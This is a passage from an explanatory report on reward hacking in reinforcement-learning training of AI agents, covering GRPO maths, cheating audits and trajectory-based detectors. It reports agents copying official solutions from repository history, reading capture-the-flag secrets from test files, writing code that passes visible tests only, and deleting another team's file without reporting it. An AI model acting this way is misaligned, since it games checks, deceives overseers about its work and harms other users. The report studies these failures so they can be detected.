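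A shortcut that wrongly receives a reward of 1 scores the same as a real solution, and a correct solution that wrongly receives 0 scores the same as no attempt. On the probability task, only an incorrect answer can pass, so it scores higher than a correct one.

To test how task quality affects training, Yao and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on about 3,500 tasks that had passed their checks and, separately, on 3,500 tasks picked at random from the whole collection. The model averaged 12.5 out of 100 on four benchmarks before this training, 17.7 after training on the random tasks, and 19.4 after training on the filtered ones.

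So even the random tasks, many of them faulty, produced about three quarters of the improvement. The remaining gap of 1.7 points can't be attributed to bad verifiers alone, because the run on filtered tasks also penalised repeating similar commands, and Yao and colleagues had removed tasks that GPT-5.4 could not solve in two attempts. With three repeats of each measurement, the gap is only about twice its standard error.

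They also compared training on the filtered tasks with training on the full collection, using models of 2 to 27 billion parameters. The filtered set had less than 30% as many tasks, but the average improvement from training was 106% larger on one benchmark and 30% larger on another. This supports the view that reliable rewards matter more than the number of tasks, but the results for the full collection came from its developers' own report, and the training conditions differed slightly.

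### Two search agents with equal accuracy

A verifier can grade every answer accurately without the reward reflecting an important difference in behaviour. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes two versions of a question-answering agent with a search tool. Both had the same exact-match accuracy (the share of answers that match the reference answer), but one searched and based its answers on what it found, while the other ignored the tool and answered from memory.

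Verma gives no figures for this pair, so the case illustrates the problem without measuring its size. The difference would matter if users started asking about events after the model's training, because the version that relies on memory could only guess. If the search tool broke, the version that relies on searching might do worse, much like the robots whose gaits depended on a working sensor. If users only ask for the capitals of countries, the tie is probably harmless, and answering from memory is faster.

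Giving partial credit for answers does not remove the tie. Verma replaced the all-or-nothing reward with an F1 score, which measures how many words an answer shares with the reference:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference, and recall is the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer. If the reference is "Marie Curie" and the agent answers "Curie", precision is 1, recall is 0.5 and F1, their harmonic mean, is 0.67. The score is the same whether the agent looked up the answer or guessed. Training became more stable with F1 as the reward, but the agent still answered from memory when it should have searched, or searched and then ignored the results.

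Verma therefore also measured what the agent did along the way, including how many searches it made, whether it changed a query that had failed, and whether the text it found supported its answer. Developers can turn such measures into rewards for the process, although agents can exploit those rewards too. The measure of support can also mislead, because an agent that searches, ignores the results and answers from memory will look well grounded if the results happen to contain the same answer.

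### How often passing scores hide shortcuts

Zhao and colleagues estimated the problem from test results alone. In their benchmark, each visible test checks one feature of the software, and the hidden tests combine these features without adding new requirements. They define the reward hacking gap as

gap = visible pass rate − hidden pass rate

Almost all the agents did very well on the visible tests, but the gaps were often large. Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code had a gap of about 43 to 48 percentage points, depending on how the researchers organised its repeated attempts. Gaps also tended to be larger on bigger projects.

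However, this gap reflects both deliberate shortcuts and ordinary mistakes. One agent wrote a database that passed 100% of the visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones. It had written separate code for joining tables and for grouping results, and the grouping code could not find columns that came from a join. Zhao and colleagues do not regard this as deliberate, and they found that deliberate exploits were rare among the programs they inspected. Weaker models also had larger gaps, which suggests a lack of skill. In the simulated traffic experiment, by contrast, the larger networks exploited the reward.

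Adding visible tests that combined several features reduced the gap from 35 points to 9 on the database task but increased it by 25 points on the compiler task. On the database task, the agents could apparently do more of the work once the tests required it. Some agents probably leave out work that the tests do not check, while others try to do it and fail.

The gap can also miss shortcuts that produce correct code. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, by Adams, Patankar and Martin, describes a model in training at the AI company Poolside. The model's score on SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of real software problems, rose by 20% over a weekend to about 64%. The test environment contained the project's full version history, and the agent had found the official solution there. A copied solution passes every hidden test that the original passes, so its gap is 0.

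Adams and colleagues deleted the later history, but agents then searched for solutions on GitHub and elsewhere online. The article gives examples without estimating how common they are. One example is hard to classify. An agent working on a graphics task found a published program that solved a similar problem and used it as inspiration without copying it directly. Human programmers routinely do the same. Any estimate of the rate of cheating depends on whether it includes such cases.

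A more direct method is to read what agents did in the attempts that passed. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) audited 1,518 attempts by 22 models at 23 cybersecurity tasks in which the agent has to find a secret string called a flag. A flag copied from a website is identical to one found by solving the task, so no check on the string can distinguish the two.

When the prompt did not forbid cheating, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average, but only 26.1% without cheating, which means 37.1% of the passes involved cheating. Some models looked up published solutions, and others read the flag from the test system's files. Kouremetis also measured the models' tendency to cheat, which fell from 33.0% to 8.5% under the strictest instructions, so the rate depends on the prompt as well as the model.

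Earlier audits had found much less cheating. NIST, the US standards agency, checked whether agents had solved tasks from the security benchmark Cybench by finding the answers online. It found three cases for GPT-5, one for o3 and none for the other models it tested. Kouremetis puts this at 0.3% of the logs. The two percentages are not directly comparable, because the 0.3% is a share of all logs while the other is a share of passes, and the audits covered different models.

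Other researchers count attempts to cheat, whether or not they succeed. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, AISI, a British government institute that tests AI models, defines cheating as using a shortcut outside the task's scope or against its rules. A language model reads each run and flags such actions. Because it can miss some, AISI treats the resulting figures as lower bounds. Every model analysed tried to cheat at least some of the time. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rate for GPT-5.4 as 14.1%.

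The choice of measure can make a large difference to the reported cheating rate. Suppose an agent makes 100 attempts and passes 40, cheating in 15 of the passes and 10 of the failures. Kouremetis's measure would give 15 of 40 passes, or 37.5%, while AISI's would give 25 of 100 attempts, or 25%.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers more ordinary tasks. For each of 20 models, the company reports the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rates ranged from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). The rates are from Gray Swan's own scenarios, so they may not match how often the models cheat in everyday use.

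Gray Swan's definition also covers agents that reach the goal by crossing a boundary, even if they do not tamper with the scoring. In one scenario, an agent had to free space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and did not file a report. A verifier that checked only the amount of free space would give this agent the same reward as one that deleted only unused files.

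## What training does when rewards are tied

When two behaviours earn the same reward, the policy that training produces depends on how the algorithm turns rewards into updates. Many developers train language-model agents with GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) or a close variant, which compares the reward for each attempt at a task only with the rewards for other attempts at the same task.

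### Comparing attempts within a group

The agent makes a group of G attempts at one task, and a verifier scores each of them. The group-relative advantage of attempt i is

A_i = (r_i − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

The update makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of four attempts with rewards 1, 0, 1 and 0. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are 1, −1, 1 and −1. Every token (word or piece of a word) in an attempt gets that attempt's advantage, so the update reinforces a pointless step in a passing attempt as much as the step that solved the problem.

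For pass-or-fail rewards, *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) derives the advantages from the share of attempts in the group that pass, p̂:

A_pass = √((1 − p̂)/p̂), A_fail = −√(p̂/(1 − p̂))

If one attempt in eight passes, it gets an advantage of 2.65 and each failure gets −0.38. If seven pass, each gets 0.38 and the failure gets −2.65.

Suppose an agent makes eight attempts at the calendar bug. Three add the full leap-year rule, one adds a special case for 1900, and four fail. All four passing attempts have an advantage of 1, so training encourages the special case as strongly as each real repair.

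If all eight attempts pass or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, and the formula gives 0/0. Standard implementations then set every advantage to 0, as Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) note in *SCOPE-RL*. The group's rewards therefore don't change the agent, even if it cheated in half of the passing attempts. Other parts of the training objective, such as a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, can still change it.

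### How often a group is usable

A group is usable if it contains at least one pass and one failure. Suppose each attempt passes independently with probability p. All G attempts pass with probability p^G, and all fail with probability (1 − p)^G. Both can't happen at once, so

P(usable) = 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

| Pass rate p | G = 4 | G = 8 | G = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
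| 0.9 | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| 0.99 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.15 |

*DRIFT* (2026) uses this calculation to define problems of medium difficulty as those with pass rates between 0.2 and 0.8, where at least 83.2% of groups are usable. The share falls quickly outside that range. An agent that passes 99% of the time gets a reward-driven update from only 8% of its groups of eight. If 40% of its passes rely on a shortcut, the reward reinforces shortcuts and real solutions equally in those groups and has no effect on the shortcut in the other 92%.

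Uniform groups are common. *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (Zhang, Chen et al., 2026) reports that all attempts received the same reward in between 37% and 98% of groups, depending on the size of the model. With a 2-billion-parameter model, every attempt failed in 98% of groups, and training ended with a success rate of 0.0%. Adding a training signal based on what happened in each attempt raised the final success rate to 60.6% with the same number of attempts, so the failed attempts had contained useful information that the reward left out. Many training programs discard uniform groups and sample new ones, which gives them more usable groups but doesn't separate two behaviours that both pass.

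### What decides between tied behaviours

The starting policy often matters most. Suppose an agent chooses a real solution with probability 0.1, a shortcut with probability 0.3 and a failing approach with probability 0.6, and both the real solution and the shortcut earn 1. In a simple model, each behaviour has an adjustable preference θ, and its probability is proportional to exp(θ). The expected update is

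change in θ_i ∝ π_i × (r_i − J)

where π_i is the current probability of the behaviour and J is the current pass rate. The two rewards are equal, but the agent tries the shortcut three times as often, so at first its preference rises three times as fast. With small updates, by the time the pass rate reaches 99%, the agent takes the shortcut 95% of the time and finds the real solution 4% of the time. Dividing by the standard deviation of the group changes how fast this happens but not where it leads.

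*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising expected return is enough to cause this narrowing. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports experiments with eight randomly generated starting models, in all of which the share of valid outputs approached 1 while their variety fell towards zero.

Exploration matters because training can only reinforce what the agent tries. If the agent has a one in a thousand chance of finding the real solution on each attempt, there is a 67% chance that it never finds it in 400 attempts. The agents in the coin game probably settled on running right because always moving in one direction is easier to learn than recognising a coin.

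Regularisation can preserve the starting balance. Many developers penalise the policy for moving away from its starting point, using a measure called KL divergence and a weight β. The best policy under this combined objective has

π_i ∝ π_start,i × exp(r_i/β)

Equal rewards multiply the starting probabilities by the same factor, so the ratio between the real solution and the shortcut stays at one to three. With β = 0.2, the agent in the example would again pass 99% of the time, using the real solution 25% of the time and the shortcut 74%. That is better than 4% and 95%, but the penalty would also preserve a bad starting ratio.

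The penalty can also reduce the number of problems a model solves. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) tested it on a small language model. On a task called PantryPlan, a strong penalty kept the diversity of correct solutions at 0.93, close to the starting model's 0.91, and the model solved 82.5% of problems within eight tries. On a task called MathIR, the model trained with the same penalty solved only 20.7% within eight tries, compared with 81.6% for a method that replays correct solutions from earlier in training.

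Details of the algorithm can also break ties. The version of GRPO in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) averages each answer's update over its tokens. If a 100-token answer and a 400-token answer are both correct, each token of the shorter one is reinforced four times as strongly. Among wrong answers, each token of a longer one is penalized less.

Response length can change during training even though the reward ignores it. When Liu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model with a reward based only on whether its final answers were right, the average response grew from 5,727 tokens to 6,936 with one set of problems and to 8,228 with another. The share of reasoning steps that a language model judged useful rose only from 55% to 57% and 60%, respectively. Accuracy improved from 40% to 56% and 54%, so some of the extra length may have helped, but the reward did not penalize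 useless steps.

### When useful questions earn almost nothing

A useful action can also earn almost the same reward as a useless one because the agent does not yet know how to use the result. *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that must gather information before they answer. In one task, the agent questions a simulated patient and then chooses between possible diagnoses. In another, it works out a user's tastes by asking them to compare pairs of items. The reward depends only on the final answer.

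They tracked two abilities alongside the reward. One was choosing informative actions, which they measured in the medical task by counting the new clinical facts each question brought out. The other was belief updating, or how far the replies moved the agent's stated estimates towards the truth. During training, the reward rose and belief updating improved a little, but the agent's ability to choose informative actions stalled or got worse.

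Weak belief updating makes the value of a good question hard to detect. Suppose two diagnoses are equally likely, and the reply to a good question would let a careful agent pick the right one 90% of the time. After a useless question, the agent can only guess, and is right 50% of the time. If a careless agent uses the reply in just one case in ten, the good question raises its success rate to only 54%. By the earlier formula for the number of episodes a comparison needs, with σ = 0.5, detecting the gap takes about 25 attempts with each question for the careful agent and about 2,450 for the careless one. Training therefore does very little to reinforce good questions in the careless agent. If it asks few of them, it also gets few informative replies from which to learn better belief updating.

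To test this account, Zou and colleagues kept the sequences of actions fixed and replaced the agent's own belief updating with hand-written rules or a stronger language model. The informativeness of the actions then correlated much more strongly with the reward. This is good evidence for the account because only the belief updating had changed. They also prove, under fairly strong assumptions, that when both abilities are low, each training update can improve them only a little, so an agent can stay there for a long time.

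They then replaced every reply from the patient with "Unknown":

| Medical task | Real replies | Every reply "Unknown" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 41.25 | 30.50 | 10.75 |
| After training | 61.00 | 55.50 | 5.50 |

Training raised the score by 25 points when the patient revealed nothing and by about 20 when the patient answered. Most of the improvement therefore seems to have come from better guesses based on the opening description. The trained agent also stuck to its initial judgement more often. Someone looking only at the rising reward would probably have concluded that the agent was getting better at interviewing patients.

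The same thing happened in a more realistic customer-service test, where both the agent and a simulated customer could make repairs. As the reward rose, the agent increasingly told the customer what to do and used its own tools less. This solved some tasks, but tasks that needed the agent's tools remained hard. The average reward was 0.20, compared with 0.50 when training also gave credit for useful steps. All the trained models were fairly small, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, so a model that starts with better belief updating might avoid the problem.

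### Turning tiny differences into full-sized updates

Dividing by the standard deviation helps an agent learn from very easy and very hard tasks. According to *Restoring the Sweet Spot* (2026), the typical size of the update for a task with pass rate p is proportional to p(1 − p) without the division and to √(p(1 − p)) with it. With the division, a task with a 50% pass rate has about five times as much influence as one with a 99% pass rate, instead of about 25 times.

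However, the division also removes information about how much the rewards differ. Suppose a task gives a reward of 10 for success and a bonus of 0.01 for tidy formatting. The table shows three possible groups of four attempts.

| What happened | Rewards | Advantages with division | Advantages without division |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt succeeded | 0, 0, 0, 10 | −0.58, −0.58, −0.58, 1.73 | −2.5, −2.5, −2.5, 7.5 |
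| All failed, one was tidy | 0, 0, 0, 0.01 | −0.58, −0.58, −0.58, 1.73 | −0.0025, −0.0025, −0.0025, 0.0075 |
| All failed, none was tidy | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

Dividing by the standard deviation gives a tidy failure the same encouragement as a success, although its reward is a thousand times smaller. Min-max normalisation magnifies noise in reported scores in the same way, but here the magnified difference changes the agent. Programs usually add a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, but a typical value of 10⁻⁶ is far too small to matter in this example.

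Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, shows how destructive this can be. The agents played ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks, with a reward of 10 for completing the task within 50 moves and 0 otherwise. At each step, the agent also predicted features of what it would observe next, and received

0.1 × (current prediction score − previous prediction score)

Prediction scores lie between 0 and 1. The intermediate scores cancel over an episode, so this extra reward changes the return by at most 0.1, or 1% of the reward for success. The formula resembles potential-based shaping, but its guarantee does not apply here because the potential depends on the agent's own predictions.

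The training program compared individual steps, pooling up to about 200 of them from four attempts, so the cancellation did not protect the agents. Prediction scores that rise and fall can add up to almost zero over an episode and still differ from step to step. When all four attempts failed, only those differences and small penalties for invalid moves remained. The division turned them into advantages with magnitudes between 5 and 9, compared with about 0.1 without it.

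The table shows the results for a 4-billion-parameter model, tested on 140 games after training.

| Rewards used in training | Division by standard deviation | Games won |
|---|---|---|
| Task only (three runs) | Yes | 40.7%, 42.9%, 48.6% |
| Task and prediction (two runs) | Yes | 0.0%, 0.7% |
| Task and prediction, ignoring groups where all attempts failed | Yes | 40.7% |
| Task and prediction | No | 52.9% |
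| Task only | No | 57.9% |

Without the division, the agent with the prediction reward won about as many games as the agents trained on the task alone. The prediction reward was no longer harmful, but it did not help, since the agent without it did slightly better. Ignoring the groups in which every attempt failed also prevented the collapse, which supports Wang's explanation that those groups were the main cause.

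The 4-billion-parameter agent's success rate reached 34% after 25 updates, then collapsed to zero by update 85. By then it was using all 50 moves in every game and predicting its observations perfectly. Wang compares this to an old puzzle about why an agent that minimises surprise would not sit in a dark room. As the agent moved towards predictable situations, it completed fewer tasks. More groups therefore consisted entirely of failures, which made the prediction reward even more influential. Removing the division after the collapse did not restore the agent's performance.

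Making the extra reward smaller didn't help either. Agents trained with weights of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1 all collapsed. Multiplying the reward by a constant multiplies both its deviations from the mean and its standard deviation, so the constant cancels when one is divided by the other. A designer who adds a small term to break a tie therefore can't rely on its size to keep it harmless.

Most variants had only one training run, and all used models from the Qwen3 family. But the prediction reward also caused a collapse in an online shopping task, where the success rate was 1.0% with it and 60.4% without it. In the household game, training did not collapse with three algorithms that don't divide by the standard deviation within a group.

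Wang also replaced the prediction reward with random noise of the same variance. The noise favoured no behaviour, yet it cut the agent's success rate in tests during training to 23.4%, about half that of the agent trained on the task alone. The rate did not fall to zero, presumably because an agent can't learn to control noise.

### Training on coin flips

A reward can act like random noise on a property it does not measure. Suppose two attempts in a group of four use a real solution and two use a shortcut, and each attempt passes half the time. If both real solutions pass and both shortcuts fail, which happens one time in 16, training pushes the agent towards real solutions. The reverse result is equally likely and pushes it towards shortcuts. These pushes cancel on average, but a single training run can still drift in one direction.

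Mao and colleagues measured how far performance can drift when the reward contains no information about correctness. They set each response's reward to 1 or 0 by a fair coin flip and compared this with ordinary training on correct answers. With four responses per group, the usable-group formula gives 87.5% for coin flips, so most groups produced an update even though the rewards were random.

For any fixed set of responses, swapping heads and tails reverses every advantage. Both outcomes are equally likely, so the expected update from the rewards is zero. Individual updates are not zero, though, and their typical size and direction depend on the model and the prompts. Their effects on behaviour may not cancel, since a step in one direction may improve accuracy by more than the opposite step reduces it.

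The main experiments used versions of OLMo-2, a 7-billion-parameter language model, saved at different points in its original training. Each run trained the model for 500 updates on arithmetic problems, then tested it on 200 new ones. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Starting version | Before | Correct rewards (4 runs) | Coin flips (8 runs) | Average change with coin flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
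| End of pre-training | 2.5 | 61.5 to 90.5 | 2.0 to 13.0 | +4.3 |
| 5 billion tokens later | 13.5 | 98.5 to 100 | 2.5 to 77.5 | +26.8 |
| 13 billion tokens later | 19.0 | 98.5 to 100 | 0 to 20.0 | −11.8 |
| 21 billion tokens later | 26.0 | 98.0 to 100 | 3.0 to 89.5 | +13.3 |

Coin-flip rewards sometimes produced very large gains, but the results varied widely between runs and between versions of the model. Correct rewards were much more reliable. A single run in which an agent shifts towards honest solutions is therefore weak evidence that its reward favours them, and several runs from the same starting point would be stronger evidence.

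The starting model strongly influenced the result. In a separate experiment, Mao and colleagues trained the first two versions in the table on the same responses with the same coin flips, 16 times for each source of responses. When the responses came from the earlier version, the earlier version gained 0.6 points on average and the later one gained 4.5. When they came from the later version, the earlier version gained 2.9 points on average and the later one gained 13.7.

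The prompts mattered too. Using a version of the model from even later in training, they replaced the arithmetic questions with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a maths problem, accuracy changed by more than ten points in 16 of 32 runs, rising in four and falling in 12. When they made the whole prompt random, accuracy didn't change by that much in any run.

Some of the apparent gains in arithmetic probably reflect how the models presented their answers. Fifteen of the coin-flip runs in the main experiments ended with at least 50% of answers correct. When Mao and colleagues counted only answers in the requested format, all 15 fell below 50%, and most fell to zero. Some models also answered the question and then made up another, so the scoring program could pick up a number from the wrong problem. With a scorer that stopped at the next question, the version from the end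 of pre-training scored 41.5% before coin-flip training, instead of 2.5%. Coin-flip training may therefore have changed both when a model stopped writing and how well it could calculate.

Random updates can also destroy an ability that a model has just learned. In five further runs, the model received correct rewards for the first 50 updates and rewards set by coin flips for the remaining 450. Three runs ended with accuracies between 54% and 90.5%. The other two had reached 78.5% and 90.5% by update 100, but ended at 1% and 3%.

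## Finding the failure by comparing what agents do

When a reward function gives two behaviours the same return, training can produce either one, and the final return doesn't show which, so the designer has to look at the behaviour itself. Comparing agents makes this easier, because if two agents get nearly the same return but behave very differently, the reward function may be leaving something out.

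### A procedure for finding ties

1. Collect agents that ought to get different scores. Include trained agents from several runs, one that acts at random, one that does nothing, and some scripted agents that do the task badly on purpose.
2. Run them all from the same starting conditions and calculate their returns.
3. Measure their behaviour with something that does not depend on the reward.
4. List the pairs that are close in return and far apart in behaviour, and watch recordings of them.

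Take the standing and walking robots again. Suppose the designer adds a script that makes a robot walk backwards, then measures how far each robot gets from its starting point.

| Pair of agents | Gap in normalised return | Gap in final position |
|---|---|---|
| Walks forwards, stands still | 0.02 | 15 m |
| Walks forwards, walks backwards | 0 | 30 m |
| Stands still, acts at random | 0.98 | about 0 m |
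| Walks forwards, second training run | 0 | 0.2 m |

The reward counts walking in any direction, a gap that the backwards walker reveals but the standing robot does not. To decide how different two agents' behaviour must be to count as far apart, the designer can measure the same agent twice and see how much the results differ by chance.

Scripted agents are useful because they need no training and can show behaviours that training didn't reach. If a script scores well while doing the task badly, as the backwards-hopping and rocking humanoids did in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, the reward has a gap regardless of what any algorithm learns. However, somebody has to think of the bad behaviour first, and even if the script scores as well as a trained agent, training may never find that behaviour.

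### Describing agents by the states they visit

The third step needs a measure of behaviour. *General Characterization of Agents by States they Visit* (Kanervisto, Kinnunen and Hautamäki, 2020) shows that comparing the actions two agents would take in a fixed list of states can mislead. In one of the paper's small grid worlds, two agents choose almost the same actions everywhere, but a single different move at a doorway keeps one of them out of half the world. In another, the agents' actions differ only in squares that neither can reach, so the comparison gives a large difference between agents that behave identically. The comparison also becomes misleading as the environment gets more random, because both agents end up wandering in the same way while their chosen actions stay as different as before.

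Kanervisto and colleagues therefore compare the states that agents visit. The simplest version divides the states into bins, calculates the share of time p(s) that each agent spends in each bin, and takes

distance = ½ Σ |p_A(s) − p_B(s)|

The distance is 0 if the agents spend the same share of their time in each bin and 1 if they never visit the same bin. If two four-step routes to a door share only the first and last of their five squares, the distance between them is 0.6. The method works well when a few numbers describe the state. A simulated two-legged walker has 24 measurements, so dividing each into ten gives 10²⁴ possible bins, and the program ran out of memory on that task.

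For larger problems, they borrowed a technique from speaker recognition:

1. Pool the states from all the agents and fit a set of overlapping clusters to them. Each cluster k has a centre μ_k, a spread σ_k and a weight w_k.
2. For each agent, count the states n_k that fall in each cluster and calculate their average E_k. A state between two clusters counts partly towards both.
3. Move each centre towards the agent's own average. The new centre is αE_k + (1 − α)μ_k, where α = n_k / (n_k + r) and r is a constant.
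4. Use the list of new centres, called a policy supervector, as the description of the agent.

For a single measurement, such as speed, the distance between two agents is

distance = ½ Σ w_k (μ_A,k − μ_B,k)² / σ_k²

Suppose a cluster is centred on a speed of 0.5 metres per second, an agent averages 1.0 there, and r is 16. The centre moves to 0.875 if the agent has 48 states in the cluster, but only to 0.6 if it has four. This keeps a few unusual states from distorting the description, but it also means that a rare event has little effect on it, so a robot that breaks a vase once in a thousand steps would look much like one that never does.

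Kanervisto and colleagues tested the method on five control tasks, with three trained agents per task and 100 saved versions of each. With 64 clusters and few recorded episodes, the distances were more stable than those from most alternatives. They also checked that agents with different returns tended to be far apart. That is a weak test of whether the method can distinguish agents with the *same* return, although in a grid world the visited states did separate two equally good routes.

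The method also ignores the order of the states and any action that leaves the state unchanged, and it requires all the agents to run in the same environment. It can detect only differences in what the designer chooses to record. If the record contains only the robot's position, it won't show that the robot knocked over a vase with its arm.

### States in which two agents disagree

A large distance shows that two agents behave differently but not where. *Contrastive Explanations for Comparing Preferences of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Gajcin, Nair and colleagues, 2021) presents a method for finding the states in which two agents would choose different actions. It requires both agents' policies, their estimates of each action's value, and a simulator that can return to an earlier state.

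The program runs agent A and checks at every step what agent B would do. When their choices differ, it runs each agent separately from that state for up to ten steps and records where each ends up. It then returns to that state and continues with A. Following both agents for several steps deals with the doorway problem because it shows whether their different actions lead to different places.

Many disagreements arise only because one agent is less skilled. To find differences in strategy, Gajcin and colleagues keep a disagreement only if it meets three conditions:

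- Both agents are confident. The program converts each agent's action values Q into shares, exp(Q) divided by the sum of exp(Q) over all actions. The largest share, averaged over the two agents, must exceed 0.8.
- The agents value the starting state about equally, within 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.
- Each agent values its own end state about as highly as the other values its own, again within 0.1.

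A statistical test then picks out the features, such as speed, that differ between the two sets of end states.

Gajcin and colleagues tried this on a simulated car that had to merge into a lane occupied by another car. A cautious agent slowed down and merged behind the other car. They compared it with agents whose reward gave increasing weight to progress along the road, over 1,000 episodes each.

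| Weight on progress | Disagreements with the cautious agent | Left after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,490 | 0 |
| 2 | 2,779 | 182 |
| 3 | 2,464 | 216 |
| 4 | 2,756 | 927 |

The filtered counts match what the cars did. With a weight of 1, the agent merged behind the other car, and with higher weights it sped up and merged in front. The unfiltered counts are much less informative, because even pairs of agents trained on the same reward disagreed between 1,843 and 2,910 times. The filter removed all of those disagreements, as well as every disagreement with agents that had barely been trained.

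The confidence condition suits agents with different rewards, as in this experiment. When agents share a reward, it can remove the ties that a designer is looking for. If two routes have equal returns, an agent with accurate estimates gives both first moves the same value, so neither can have a share above 0.5. A designer looking for ties should probably drop this condition and keep the other two. The shares also depend on the scale of the reward. With two actions worth 10 and 9, the larger share is 0.73, but doubling every reward raises it to 0.88, which is past the threshold.

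The method compares only two agents at a time, and it finds only disagreements along A's path. Running it again with the agents swapped would cover B's path too.

### Action and component statistics

Simple counts can reveal a lot with little effort. To examine how roughly their controllers used the motors, Seyde and colleagues sorted the commands from 1,000 steps into 11 equal bins between −1 and 1. A controller that uses only full power puts all its commands in the two outermost bins. On one robot task, the ordinary controller used full power to swing a pole up and then commands near zero to balance it.

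A histogram of the commands doesn't record their order. A motor that runs forwards for 500 steps and then backwards for 500 has the same histogram as one that reverses at every step, though the second would wear out much faster. Counting reversals distinguishes them, since the first motor reverses once and the second 999 times.

The same kind of summary works for each term of a reward and for quantities the reward leaves out. Recording the maximum as well as the total helps, because the total can hide a brief spike such as the robot arm's dangerous push on a patient. For language-model agents, Cherep and colleagues suggest measuring the size and complexity of a code change, which may indicate whether a repair is general or tailored to the tests. They also suggest checking whether a customer-service agent talks for longer when a complaint is harder, because an agent that responds the same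 way to every complaint is probably following a script.

These statistics cover only what the designer chose to count. An unusual value is a reason to look further but doesn't prove a failure, since a long code change can be a good fix.

### Changing the environment

Some differences between agents appear only when conditions change. To find them, the designer runs both agents in the original environment and in an altered one, then compares how much each agent's score or behaviour changes. Raffin and colleagues did this by disturbing a sensor, and found that only some of their robots depended on it.

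Each alteration should change only one thing. Cherep and colleagues describe a framework that intercepts web pages before they reach a shopping agent and changes details such as a product's price or rating. Because the rest of the page stays the same, any change in what the agent buys must come from the altered detail or from chance. The agents they tested were far more sensitive to these details than human shoppers were.

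In coding tasks, new test inputs serve the same purpose. *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents* (2026) describes a mathematical problem whose two public examples were 3 and 7. The agent learned to return 1 for every number one less than a power of two, which is correct for 3 and 7 but wrong for 15, where the answer is 5. The paper's system found such shortcuts by looking for new inputs on which programs disagreed, so it did not need to know the right answers in advance. It then added tests for those inputs. On tasks with only two or three examples, the rate of reward hacking during training fell from 22.3% to 2.1%.

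If all the programs share a mistake, their disagreements won't reveal it. A drop in score may also reflect a lack of skill rather than a different strategy, and altering the task can make it unfair even to an agent that was doing what the designer wanted.

### Detectors that read trajectories

A trajectory is the record of what an agent observed and did in one episode. Reading thousands of them by hand is impractical, so Belenky, Itria and Johns trained a small neural network to do it (*Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, 2026). Their data came from *Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 331 command-line tasks with verifiers that an agent can fool. It includes 3,632 trajectories in which agents fooled the verifier and 2,352 honest solutions.

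The agents that cheated had been told to look for exploits. Belenky and colleagues used versions of the trajectories without that instruction and discarded 1,246 in which the agent's own text still referred to it. They added 2,376 trajectories of agents that had been given the instruction but had not earned a reward by cheating. The resulting dataset had 7,114 trajectories. They kept 690 of these for testing, all from tasks the network had not seen.

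The network turns each trajectory into a list of 128 numbers. During training, it learned to place trajectories far apart if they differed in whether the agent earned the reward, whether it cheated and whether it had been told to. A simple classifier then uses these numbers to estimate the probability that the agent cheated.

The table shows the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen case of cheating gets a higher score than a randomly chosen case without cheating. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

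| Detector and test | AUC | Cheating caught at a 5% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Small network, all 690 trajectories | 0.947 | 83% |
| Small network, 442 rewarded trajectories | 0.965 | 91% |
| GPT-5.4 as judge, same 442 | 0.951 | 71% |
| Small network, agent's reasoning removed | 0.621 | 9% |
| Small network retrained without the reasoning | 0.763 | 23% |

The second and third rows matter most here. All 442 of those trajectories earned the reward, so telling them apart by reward alone would be no better than guessing. The small network did slightly better than GPT-5.4, and Belenky and colleagues estimate that the network costs about ten thousand times less per trajectory.

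But in that comparison, all the agents that cheated had been told to and none of the honest ones had, so some of the apparent accuracy may come from traces of the instruction. GPT-5.4 gave a median suspicion score of 0.94 to agents that had been told to cheat but did not, and 0.05 to agents that had never been told to. The first row of the table includes agents that had been told to cheat but did not, and the small network still did well.

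The last two rows show that the network relies mainly on what agents write about their reasoning. The commands and their results contain some information about cheating, but much less. All the trajectories come from three language models, so the network's accuracy on other agents is unknown.

Even a good detector produces many false alarms when cheating is rare. If 10 of 1,000 runs involve cheating, a detector with the accuracy in the first row would catch about eight of them and wrongly flag about 50 others, so only about one alarm in seven would be correct.

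*RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) found similar overall accuracy in a broader test of six language models as detectors, using 5,021 responses from six datasets. The best model had an AUC of 0.962. However, among the models tested on all six datasets, the four strongest were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate on the two datasets that involved using tools over many turns. The datasets also differ in other ways, so tool use may not be the cause.

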